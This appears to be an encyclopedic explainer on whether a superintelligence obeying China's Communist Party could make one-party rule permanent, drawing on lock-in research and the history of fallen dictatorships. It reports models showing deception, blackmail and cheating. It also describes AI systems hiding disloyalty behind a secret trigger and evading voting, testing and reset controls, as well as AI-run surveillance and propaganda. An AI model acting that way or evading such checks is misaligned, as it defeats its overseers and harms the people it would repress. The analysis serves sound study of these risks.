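# Permanent authoritarian rule if an aligned superintelligence obeys a one-party state

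## What does the scenario assume?

Stable totalitarianism means total control of a society, lasting for many centuries or forever. No government has achieved it. Since at least 2005, economists and philosophers, joined later by people who build AI systems, have written a small literature on whether new technology could make it possible. In the version that concerns China, engineers build a superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or many copies of one, that far exceeds human experts in nearly all mental work. They also solve the technical problem of making it do what its controller wants. The controller is China's party-state, in which the government, courts, army and police answer to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The CCP then commands a workforce that never tires, defects or disobeys, and the causes that brought down earlier one-party regimes may no longer apply. The same reasoning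 would hold if an American president or the heads of an AI company controlled the system.

### What "aligned" means

In this scenario, an "aligned" system is one that reliably tries to do what its controller wants, whether or not those wants are good. This is narrower than the everyday sense in AI safety, which is often that the system is good for people. The system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it obeys.

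In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. One danger is that this country has hostile aims of its own. Another is that it follows instructions, like a country of mercenaries, and a dictator or rogue company gives them. Solving alignment removes the first danger but not the second. It may even make the second worse, because mercenaries are more useful to whoever commands them when they obey reliably.

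The engineering could also serve many different goals. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists some that future AI systems could preserve over very long periods: democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or whatever some chosen group of people would have wanted. Developers can make an otherwise obedient system refuse dangerous or illegal orders, but a ruler who controlled the training and wrote the laws could leave those exceptions out.

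### Five conditions

Permanent rule by this route requires all of the following:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence obeys its controller, and goes on obeying.
3. The controller is the Chinese party-state.
4. The controller can defeat challengers at home and, in the stronger version, abroad as well.
5. The controller does not later choose to open up.

Each of the five conditions can fail while the other four hold, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. If each had an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones were met, the whole scenario would have about a one in three chance.

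Superintelligence may come late or never. Amodei thinks that "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to run as millions of copies, could be one or two years away but could also be considerably further off. The scenario might not require superintelligence, though. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they consider anything beyond that unimportant to their argument.

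The scenario assumes that the superintelligence obeys the party, but how to make AI systems obedient is an unsolved problem. Amodei reports that developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in their models, and he compares training a model to growing something rather than building it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if developers keep making AI systems more capable and more numerous without solving alignment, the systems themselves could end up ruling. The party could then lose power without anyone else in China gaining any.

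China may also fail to get such a system, or get it too late to matter. Amodei ranks the country second only to the United States in AI, but several years behind in mass-producing the most advanced chips. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, took the threat more seriously than most. He thought China could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. He acknowledged that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or decide that AI threatened the party and stifle it with regulation, but he would not count on either.

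Defeating domestic challengers is quite different from defeating foreign ones. A regime's citizens would have nothing comparable to its superintelligence, but it would also face foreign states with nuclear weapons and perhaps superintelligences of their own. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, but grants that it might. A regime could therefore become impossible to overthrow from within while remaining an ordinary great power abroad.

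The last assumption is that the party will keep wanting to rule this way. A party secure against every rival could still relax its rule if its leaders changed their minds or a successor disagreed with them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that perhaps almost nobody would want to found an institution whose goal they could never revise. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the CCP's intentions.

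The party has at least stated an interest in lasting. Its Central Committee met from October 26 to 29, 2026, and adopted a communiqué, whose official English text appeared as People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). A Bulgarian version, 24 Chasa's *20-ият ЦК на ККП публикува официалното си комюнике от Петия пленум* (2026), includes a passage on how a regime can escape the cycle of rise and decline. The party's two answers are to let the people supervise the government and to practise "self-revolution", its term for disciplining and renewing itself from within. This is good evidence that the present leadership thinks about permanence, but weak evidence about what a General Secretary would want in 2060, with no enemies left to fear.

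### How the Chinese party-state works

The CCP runs a hierarchy that parallels the government and stands above it. Party leaders outrank their government counterparts down to the level of small towns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), so a provincial party secretary outranks the governor. Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* therefore treats the separate Chinese state as only nominal. The party has about 100 million members, 7 per cent of the population. Above them are a Central Committee of 205 full members, then a Politburo of about two dozen, then a Politburo Standing Committee of seven, which makes the most important decisions. The General Secretary leads all of these bodies. Xi Jinping has held that post since 2012, along with the chair of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, the armed police and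 the militia. These forces formally serve the party, not the country. Another party commission oversees the supreme court, the prosecutors, the police and the security service. Xi is also President. That post carries few powers, but it was the only one of the three with a constitutional limit of two consecutive terms. In March 2018 the national legislature, whose delegates all come from party-approved lists, removed the limit. Xi began a third term as General Secretary in 2022 and as President in 2023.

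Power has become more concentrated since then. By the end of October 2026, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, purges had reduced the seven-seat military commission to Xi and the general who had led its anti-corruption work. The next party congress, due in the second half of 2027, will probably settle whether Xi gets a fourth term as party leader. This makes "the party-state" an ambiguous principal. It could mean a party of 100 million, a committee of seven or one man in his seventies, and a system built to obey the man would need new instructions when he died.

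### Two definitions of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for the moment at which a society's path becomes fixed. For the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, this happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. The idea is central to his account of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Such a catastrophe could be extinction or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

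Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, and far fewer outcomes have a non-negligible probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course.

The definitions give different answers in this scenario. Suppose a General Secretary commands an obedient superintelligence and could restore free elections with one order. Change is almost impossible for his subjects but easy for him, so whether Ord's definition applies depends on whose options count. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the definition for this reason. AI adds to the difficulty, because it is hard to say whether a system "could" hold elections if its makers designed it so that it never would.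 Under the uncertainty definition, the General Secretary's ability to give the order matters only to the extent that he or a successor is likely to give it. If such rulers keep their power and pass it to people like themselves in nearly all similar histories, lock-in has already happened, even though one man could still undo it.

The uncertainty definition counts as lock-in both a ruler who fixes his own opinions in place and a thoughtful society that has examined its values for so long that it is unlikely to change them, but would still listen to an argument. Its proponents admit this drawback. Calling an outcome lock-in therefore does not mean that it is bad. Lock-in can also happen gradually, without a specific date. For example, a regime might first invest in stability for a few decades, then for a few centuries.

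Both accounts treat lock-in as the point after which some important feature of society is very unlikely to change for a very long time. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling in any given year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, it would have to keep the yearly risk at about one in 1,400. To make one-party rule permanent, AI would have to keep the risk about that low, and evidence that it makes a regime somewhat harder to overthrow falls well short of showing this.

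### One country, several blocs, one world

The scenario has three versions, which differ in scale. In the smallest, the party rules China permanently while other countries govern themselves, trade with it and arm against it. In the middle version, several powers each have strong AI, none can overpower the rest, and each represses its own people. Amodei compares this to the rival empires of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the largest, one regime rules everyone. Intermediate cases are also possible, because a government can spread its methods to countries it does not rule. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome both in China and in autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology.

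Size matters because the strongest arguments for permanence apply to the largest case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AI-run institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, or if it already had uncontested dominance. They expect foreign intervention, a historical cause of collapse, to disappear only if the world is highly unified. Their argument doesn't show that a China surrounded by armed rivals would last as long. The world of closed blocs falls in between, because no freer society would remain to show people another way to live, but each bloc would still have neighbours capable of attacking it.

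### How the worry developed

The economist Bryan Caplan raised the question before anyone tied it closely to AI. In a preview on Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. If by luck, later dictators might learn to avoid their predecessors' mistakes. He thought the main technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession, and the main political danger was movement towards world government. The finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), appeared in a volume on global catastrophes edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand or more. He acknowledged that the figure involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. He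 also warned that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could become the excuse for world government.

Sixteen years after Caplan, Aschenbrenner described a robotic army and police force, programmed to obey one leader perfectly, which would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. He named the CCP as the regime that might get it and concluded that a democratic alliance had to stay ahead. This is nearly the opposite of Caplan's advice, because Caplan feared unified power more than most of the threats people wanted to use it against. Amodei fears the CCP most and also wants democracies to lead, but he worries about democracies themselves, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

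The later versions are more specific than Caplan's but don't rest on much more evidence. Caplan could point to the Soviet Union, Mao's China and Nazi Germany. Aschenbrenner relies on projected AI progress and on analogies such as the 1991 Gulf War, where a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology let an American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground war. Amodei writes that nothing in his essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. He also has a stake in the outcome because his company competes to build the most advanced AI and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

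## What has ended one-party rule until now?

One-party regimes have fallen to foreign armies, mass protest, coups, lost elections and reforms by their own leaders. No communist party has yet governed for eighty years. The Soviet party ruled for 74, the Chinese party reached 77 in October 2026, and North Korea's has ruled about a year longer than China's.

### How long dictatorships last

The answer depends on what counts as one regime. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and makes the important decisions. By that definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, one under the shahs and one under the clerics. China has had one since 1949, although life changed greatly between Mao Zedong's rule and Deng Xiaoping's.

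Three political scientists counted 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries of more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for both military juntas and personal dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments. Juntas had about a 13 per cent chance of falling in any year, against about 2 per cent for monarchies. According to Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book by the same political scientists, autocracies run through a dominant party last twice as long as those without one. Once schooling, jobs and travel depend on party ties, most people stay loyal or at least quiet.

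Authoritarian regimes born in violent social revolution, such as China's, have lasted longer than others. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) compared all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. Revolutionary regimes averaged nearly 40 years in power and the others 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*. Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022) quotes the finding that revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the annual rate of the others.

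If ordinary autocracies last 15 years on average, about one in 15 falls each year. A fifth of that rate is a little over 1 per cent a year, nearly twenty times the yearly risk at which a regime would have even odds of lasting a thousand years.

The advantage a regime gains from coming to power through revolution may also fade. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) traces it to the early years, when radical change provokes a violent counter-revolution. The fight nearly destroys the new regime, but a regime that survives comes out with a united leadership and a strong state. The generation that fought China's civil war no longer governs, and the party has to produce unity by other means, including purges.

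### Who removes the ruler

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people they know. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied rulers who left office between 1946 and 2008 for reasons other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish the cause for 303 of them.

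| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik's explanation is that no independent court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, so the allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. That threat weakens each time he takes a little more power and they don't react. A few rulers take enough power to be safe from their own circle, and their rule ends in some other way. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi. Xi Jinping's purge of the military commission looks like a move toward this kind of safety, though outsiders can't tell how much power his colleagues still hold.

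Removing a ruler usually leaves the regime in place. When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet party went on governing. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy. Democracy followed in nearly three-quarters of cases where the regime lost an election or insiders changed the rules, but in fewer than one in five where a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion brought it down. Geddes and colleagues caution that conditions inside the country might explain both the peaceful exit and the democracy that followed.

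Their data also suggest why some parties give up power. Of the personal dictators who lost office, 69 per cent faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. When a party regime became a democracy, its last leader avoided all three in 80 per cent of cases. A party that loses power can compete for it again, which a strongman usually cannot do. If one man gains full control of the CCP, he will have more to fear from stepping down than a committee would.

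### Four parties that lost power

In the **Soviet Union**, one-party rule ended after a reformer came to power. Three elderly leaders died within two and a half years, and in March 1985 the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, aged 54. Falling oil prices were cutting the state's foreign earnings. Gorbachev allowed open criticism, held partly competitive elections in 1989 and gave up the party's constitutional monopoly of power in 1990. By then many senior officials had stopped believing in the system or had found better prospects in the governments of the separate republics. In August 1991 hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Few of the party's millions of members came out to defend it. The country dissolved that December.

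**East Germany** had no reformer at the top, and its leaders relied on Soviet troops that Gorbachev would not use. Its citizens could compare their lives with what they saw on West German television. In the summer and autumn of 1989 tens of thousands left through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where armed police and soldiers were waiting. No clear order to shoot came from Berlin, and the local commanders held back. The Politburo removed its leader, Erich Honecker, the following week. The state was also short of money. At the end of October its chief planner warned that just to stop its foreign debt from growing, it would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 per cent. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9, and the party lost a free election in March 1990.

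Of the four, Taiwan's **Kuomintang** is the most like the CCP. Soviet advisers helped reorganise it along Leninist lines in the 1920s, and it ruled Taiwan under martial law for 38 years. Its army and police could probably have kept it in power for longer. In 1986 opponents founded an illegal party, and President Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the previous dictator, chose to tolerate it. He lifted martial law in 1987 and died six months later. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, continued the reforms until a direct presidential election in 1996, which he won. Taiwan depended on American arms and goodwill, and its growing middle class had close ties with the United States, so comparison with other countries mattered here as well. The Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000 and won it back eight years later.

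Mexico's **Institutional Revolutionary Party** (PRI) had largely solved the problem of succession. Each president served a single six-year term and in effect picked the next. The party held the presidency for 71 years, mostly by handing out jobs, contracts and subsidies, and by cheating when that was not enough. This system weakened after the debt crisis of 1982, when the government sold or closed most of its state firms and left the party with far less to distribute. Another crash in 1994–95 discredited the party's management of the economy. It accepted an independent electoral authority in 1996, lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and lost the presidency in 2000. President Ernesto Zedillo conceded on television on election night.

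Other communist regimes fell around the same time as the Soviet and East German ones. Geddes and colleagues report that of the 16 communist states that existed in 1988, five soon ceased to exist, five democratised, Afghanistan fell to warlords, and the other five, including China, Vietnam and Cuba, kept their regimes. A shared shock can therefore bring down many party regimes at once, which is not visible in the average yearly risk. A party might look secure for decades because it has not faced such a shock.

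### The general who refused

In the spring of 1989, protesters calling for political reform filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing. On May 18 the regional military command summoned Major General Xu Qinxian from hospital and told him to bring his troops into the city to enforce martial law. Xu led the 38th Group Army, one of the best units near the capital. He passed the order on to his unit but refused to lead it himself. He thought the protests were a political problem that needed a political solution.

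A military court sentenced him to five years in prison, and the party expelled him. He spent his later years away from Beijing and died in 2021. The 38th Group Army entered Beijing under other officers and was among the units that fired on civilians on the night of June 3. The army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

Xu's refusal shows that a human check existed, but also that it can be weak when one man applies it alone, since his superiors needed only to find another commander. In Romania six months later, as Svolik describes, the army used force at first but refused to continue once protests had spread across the country. Within days, its soldiers had arrested and shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu. Generals and soldiers can stop a massacre if enough of them refuse at once, but Aschenbrenner's robotic army would contain nobody who could refuse.

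### Succession and comparison

Caplan's explanation for the softening of communist rule combines two of these causes. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises it, a dictator dies, and successors who know that freer countries are richer loosen the system. After Stalin died, Khrushchev denounced his crimes, and after Mao died, Deng moved China towards a market economy. Caplan argued that a totalitarian state needs reliable successors to last, but also has to learn from freer rivals or fall behind them, and that this learning exposes its future leaders to demoralising comparisons.

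Caplan's mechanism fits Gorbachev well, and it also fits North Korea, where the ruling family has twice passed power from father to son while keeping the population isolated and poor. China is a harder case. Its leaders travelled, traded and sent their children to foreign universities, and the party gave up much of its control over daily life but kept its monopoly of power. The mechanism is better at explaining why totalitarianism softened than why one-party rule ended, and one-party rule could become permanent even if the regime remained fairly mild.

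Ageing forces successions, but the futurist Anders Sandberg has estimated that ending it would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only about four years. This is plausible because most rulers fall long before old age would have removed them. Geddes and colleagues put the average time before a dictator's ouster at about seven years.

Sandberg's estimate is an average, which makes it a poor guide to the rulers who matter most here. Stalin and Mao had defeated every rival, and both governed until they died. For a ruler in that position, ageing may be the main remaining limit on his rule. The estimate is good evidence that longer lives alone would not stop the typical dictator from losing power, but much weaker evidence about a dictator whom an obedient superintelligence protected from his colleagues and his people, and who might also leave it instructions to follow after his death.

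### Two forecasts

Caplan forecast a 5 per cent chance of a lasting world totalitarian government within the next thousand years, and revised it under several conditions, none of which concerns AI. The estimate depends heavily on the number of countries, dropping to 0.1 per cent if that number does not fall and rising to 25 per cent if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality traits became cheap and accurate, a state could use it to breed obedience. In that case he put the risk at 3 per cent if parents remained free to choose and 10 per cent if governments regulated the technology extensively.

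In a later version of its profile, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a rough calculation for the next century or so. It gave a 25 per cent chance that technology, especially AI, makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Together these give a chance of about 0.3 per cent, though the organisation says it is very unsure of all three numbers. Its article *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) also puts the chance at much less than 1 per cent.

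Caplan's forecast and the 80,000 Hours one are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about half a per cent per century. But neither is a forecast for the scenario in which the party-state already commands an obedient superintelligence and wants to rule for good. That scenario assumes the first two steps of the 80,000 Hours calculation, leaving only the last, which is put at 5 per cent. Even this may be too low for permanent rule within China alone, because the last step includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, a regime that entrenches itself in one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

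The 5 per cent estimate also rests on the assumption that the rest of the world would resist. David Althaus doubts this in *David Althaus's Shortform*, because autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before 1945. He thinks it very unlikely that one totalitarian regime will control most of humanity's future. But he puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a substantial part of it, and cause suffering on a vast scale, at perhaps more than 1 per cent, though he says he has not thought much about the number.

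## How could an obedient superintelligence keep a regime in power?

Most rulers who lost power did so because people they depended on stopped cooperating. A regime that didn't need people would be much more secure. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how such a regime might work, though it discusses institutions in general rather than China. In its account, the institution stores its aims without loss, AI workers carry them out, checks keep the workers' goals from drifting, and surveillance stops any rival from catching up.

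### Storing the ruler's aims

Rulers leave laws and testaments behind, but their successors can interpret them as they please. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a related point about the Bible, which is that nobody can ask its writers what they would think of a dilemma created by new technology. An AI system could preserve much more of the founders' views than a text does. It could discuss difficult cases with them at length while they were alive, and engineers could store a huge amount of data about them to help it predict their views on new cases. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into software, a ruler could even preserve his own mind.

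All of this would exist as digital data, which engineers can protect by keeping several copies and using the value that most of them share. Suppose each copy of a value has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the probability drops to about 0.001 per cent. Each extra pair of copies makes an error about 30 times less likely.

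Better codes need less space than this. According to the noisy-channel theorem, a basic result in information theory, a fixed multiple of extra storage can make the error rate for long messages as low as anyone wants. Running a program is harder than storing one, because errors can accumulate from step to step. The simplest solution is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The total work for a computation of *w* steps then grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so going from a million steps to a billion raises the overhead per step by only half.

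Memory chips mostly fail independently, but a fire or a meteor destroys every copy of the data in a building at once. If copies are kept in distant places and lost ones are replaced, only a worldwide disaster or deliberate destruction could remove them all. Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about one in 10,000 per century. AI systems with nuclear power or stored fuel could also survive years of darkness after a volcanic eruption, which people might not.

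### Workers who would not refuse

With AGI, a regime could eventually use AI systems as soldiers, police, administrators, farmers and power-station operators. A general strike would then achieve nothing. In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's account, people outside the system could harm the regime only by acting against it, not by refusing to work. Amodei adds that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. AI systems need not have that limit.

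The regime would gain this protection only once automation was nearly complete. It could have brilliant AI advisers years before it had enough robots to replace its soldiers and electricians, and until then a refusal like General Xu's would still matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim that a highly stable institution would be possible as soon as AGI existed.

The scenario assumes obedience, but one argument is that a regime seeking permanence would face an easier alignment problem than AI developers in general. It would only need to align human-level systems. Their values would only have to be close to the ruler's, because the alternative is to leave power to generations of human successors who might share even fewer of his views. And a dominant regime could ban rival AI systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check.

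The last reason applies only if the regime has no serious rivals. If China faced an American superintelligence, it would have to deploy competitive systems and could not spend years inspecting each one first.

### Keeping the workers' goals from drifting

An AI system has to keep learning as it works, and learning might change its goals as well as its knowledge. Engineers might find a way to keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, but this could be hard because people seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and AI systems may be similar. Error correction can't prevent this kind of change because it doesn't come from a hardware fault.

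The meaning of an instruction can also become unclear. Suppose the founding instruction is to preserve the leadership of the Communist Party. Two centuries later, AI systems do all the work that officials once did, and two bodies claim to be the party. The wording has not changed, but someone still has to decide what it means.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime could keep an untouched version of the original system and, when a hard case comes up, start a fresh copy, brief it and ask for a ruling. The copy would not have had two centuries of experience that might have changed its goals. Because the briefing could still influence the answer, the regime would start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order and have them compare conclusions. It would often reset ordinary AI workers to a thoroughly tested state. Workers that need long experience, such as researchers,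 would have supervisors that have learned less about the subject and must approve each new design. If a worker's goals might drift at random, several systems with slightly different backgrounds would judge the same question, and the majority would decide.

These votes work well only if the voters make different mistakes. Copies of one system come from the same training, so a flaw in that training affects all of them. The table shows how often a majority would be wrong if each copy were wrong 1 per cent of the time. In the first case, the copies' mistakes are fully independent. In the second, half of each copy's mistakes come from a flaw that misleads every copy at once.

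| Copies voting | Wrong, if mistakes are independent | Wrong, if half the mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

With a million copies, the last column would still show 0.50 per cent. Copying therefore protects a stored file much better than it protects a judgement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting only as a protection against drift that is effectively random. They rely on differently briefed judges, simulated crises and tools for reading a system's internal computations to guard against shared errors. But a different briefing doesn't change what training has built into every copy, and resetting a system would restore any mistake in the original version.

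Such a mistake would not necessarily threaten the regime. If every copy misunderstood the founder's views on religion in the same way, the regime would carry out the wrong policy indefinitely but remain in power. Shared mistakes about security are dangerous to the regime, because a trick that fooled one AI guard would fool them all.

Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw a signal its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. The regime could supervise any system that received an unprecedented input and inspect its internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution willing to fund the work could more likely than not build AGI that its overseers could understand in depth. But they have in mind human-level systems, which equally capable systems can test. Weaker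 systems would have to test a superintelligence. They suggest raising capability in small steps and assigning several fast testers to each slightly stronger system, but it is unknown whether this would work over many steps.

If the judges still disagreed, a cautious regime could choose an option that was safe but not ideal and keep its systems away from the question in future. It could also stop philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress, to avoid new dilemmas, though any regime with armed competitors would fall behind if it stopped developing technology.

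### Stopping rivals from catching up

For the final part of the mechanism, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a regime that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could produce loyal AI systems until they far outnumbered everyone else. It would then have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach.

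Censorship might matter less to the regime than it does to today's autocracies, since people who could not threaten it could think what they liked. The regime might still want to suppress arguments that could unsettle its own AI systems. Cybersecurity is the least certain part of this picture, because one hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised system. The danger would be greater if most of the regime's computers ran copies of the same software.

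The mechanism assumes dominance without explaining how a regime would get it. Amodei suggests that the leader's advantage may keep growing because each generation of AI can help build the next. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), an essay on the least developed parts of his own argument about AI and the long-term future, Karnofsky thinks a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of scientific progress. Both are conjectures about how quickly AI would speed up research. However, the party would not need such an advance to dominate its own citizens.

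### Four tools of AI autocracy

Amodei describes four ways in which a government could use powerful AI to take or keep power.

- **Autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones, each steered by its own AI and coordinated by a stronger one, could defeat any army and could also follow every citizen around. Drones are already important in the war in Ukraine, although he notes that they are not yet fully autonomous.
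- **Surveillance.** AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. He thinks it might be able to list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- **Propaganda.** Some people already become attached to AI companions or develop delusions while talking to chatbots. A much stronger system that knew someone for years could, he thinks, brainwash many people, and perhaps most, into any ideology.
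- **Strategic advice.** He imagines a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany in 1871, that would advise a ruler on diplomacy, military strategy, research and the economy, and on how best to use the other three tools.

Of these claims, the one about surveillance requires the least extrapolation, because current language models can already read and summarise text. The propaganda claim is the most speculative. The behaviour of people who choose an AI companion is weak evidence of how a whole population would respond to a source it distrusted, and tens of thousands of East Germans left after decades of state propaganda. A personal assistant might persuade people better than a broadcaster, but Amodei offers no evidence that it could convert most of a country. Strategic advice helps only if the ruler takes it, and dictators often reject bad news.

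Citizens might also defend themselves with their own drones, better cybersecurity or ways to resist propaganda. Amodei replies that these defences would work only if citizens had AI as powerful as the regime's, which they would not. That is persuasive if the state controls all the large data centres, but less so if useful AI can run on ordinary computers. Weapons would still be the hardest thing for citizens to match, because even with a capable AI assistant they could not secretly build a drone army under constant surveillance.

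### What it would cost to watch everyone

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the regime had AI read 20,000 tokens a day (roughly 15,000 English words) from each of China's 1.4 billion people, the total would be 28 trillion tokens a day, or about 10^16 a year. Few people write 15,000 words a day, so this leaves room for transcribed speech. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens for a small, cheap model, the reading would cost about 1 billion dollars a year, or 73 cents per person. At 1 dollar per million tokens it would cost about 10 billion, and at 10 dollars about 100 billion.

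The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is a useful comparison because it tried to watch a whole society with people. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the archive that holds its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million and reports that a new study had raised the number of informers from an earlier estimate of 174,000. That is one full-time officer for every 176 people and one informer for every 85. At the same density, China would need about 8 million officers and 16.5 million informers. If each officer cost 10,000 dollars a year, a low guess for salary and overheads, the officers alone would cost 80 billion dollars. AI reading at 10 cents per million tokens would be about 80 times cheaper, and the costs would be equal at about 8 dollars per million.

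The Stasi also did things that reading cannot replace, such as opening letters, secretly breaking into flats, intimidating dissidents and disrupting opposition groups. But it never had enough people to read everything everyone wrote.

The Stasi grew every year and was near its largest when the East German regime collapsed. Protesters occupied its offices in Erfurt on December 4, 1989, and stormed its Berlin headquarters on January 15, 1990. In Leipzig, the party had enough information but was unwilling to shoot protesters. Cheap surveillance would do far more for a regime whose police and army always obeyed.

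An AI system that looks for dissidents could also flag many innocent people. Suppose 1.4 million people, one in a thousand, are organising against the government, and the system catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 15.4 million people, about 14 million of them innocent. A second check would reduce the false alarms only if it didn't repeat the mistakes of the first. A ruthless regime might question all 15 million anyway, though this would frighten many loyal people.

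Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider an extreme version, in which one human-level AI system watches each person all day. They base the cost on eight advanced AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain and rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. Running them around the clock would cost $87,600 a year per person, or about $120 trillion for all of China, more than the world economy produced in 2022.

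The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years of decline at those rates, the most thorough surveillance would cost between $20 trillion, about the size of China's economy, and $0.4 trillion, which would be affordable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to make computing cheaper and countries much richer, and they doubt that a regime would need to watch people this closely. The cheap version of mass surveillance therefore needs little beyond present technology, while the most thorough version depends on the economic growth that AI is supposed to bring.

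### Which causes of collapse would remain?

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses four reasons why governments have not lasted.

**Outside pressure** ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. It can also change a country without an invasion. Isolated Japan had almost given up guns, but it took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Unless the world were unified, AI could only weaken this pressure. It could make China harder to invade and help censors hide how people lived elsewhere, but the party would still have to keep up with its rivals.

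AI could remove much of the problem of **ageing and succession**. AI workers don't grow old, and backups protect them from accidents and assassins. Medicine might one day stop human ageing too. But a living ruler or his successor could still change course, so the problem disappears only if the ruler gives his stored instructions final authority.

**New technology** can change which values and groups succeed. Farming brought people together in large settlements and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such changes to stop once people have invented all the major technologies. They think this could happen much earlier under a dominant regime, since no invention is likely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overthrow it. Their argument is convincing within one country, but a rival country could still make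 an important discovery first, so new technology remains a possible, though less likely, cause of a regime's fall.

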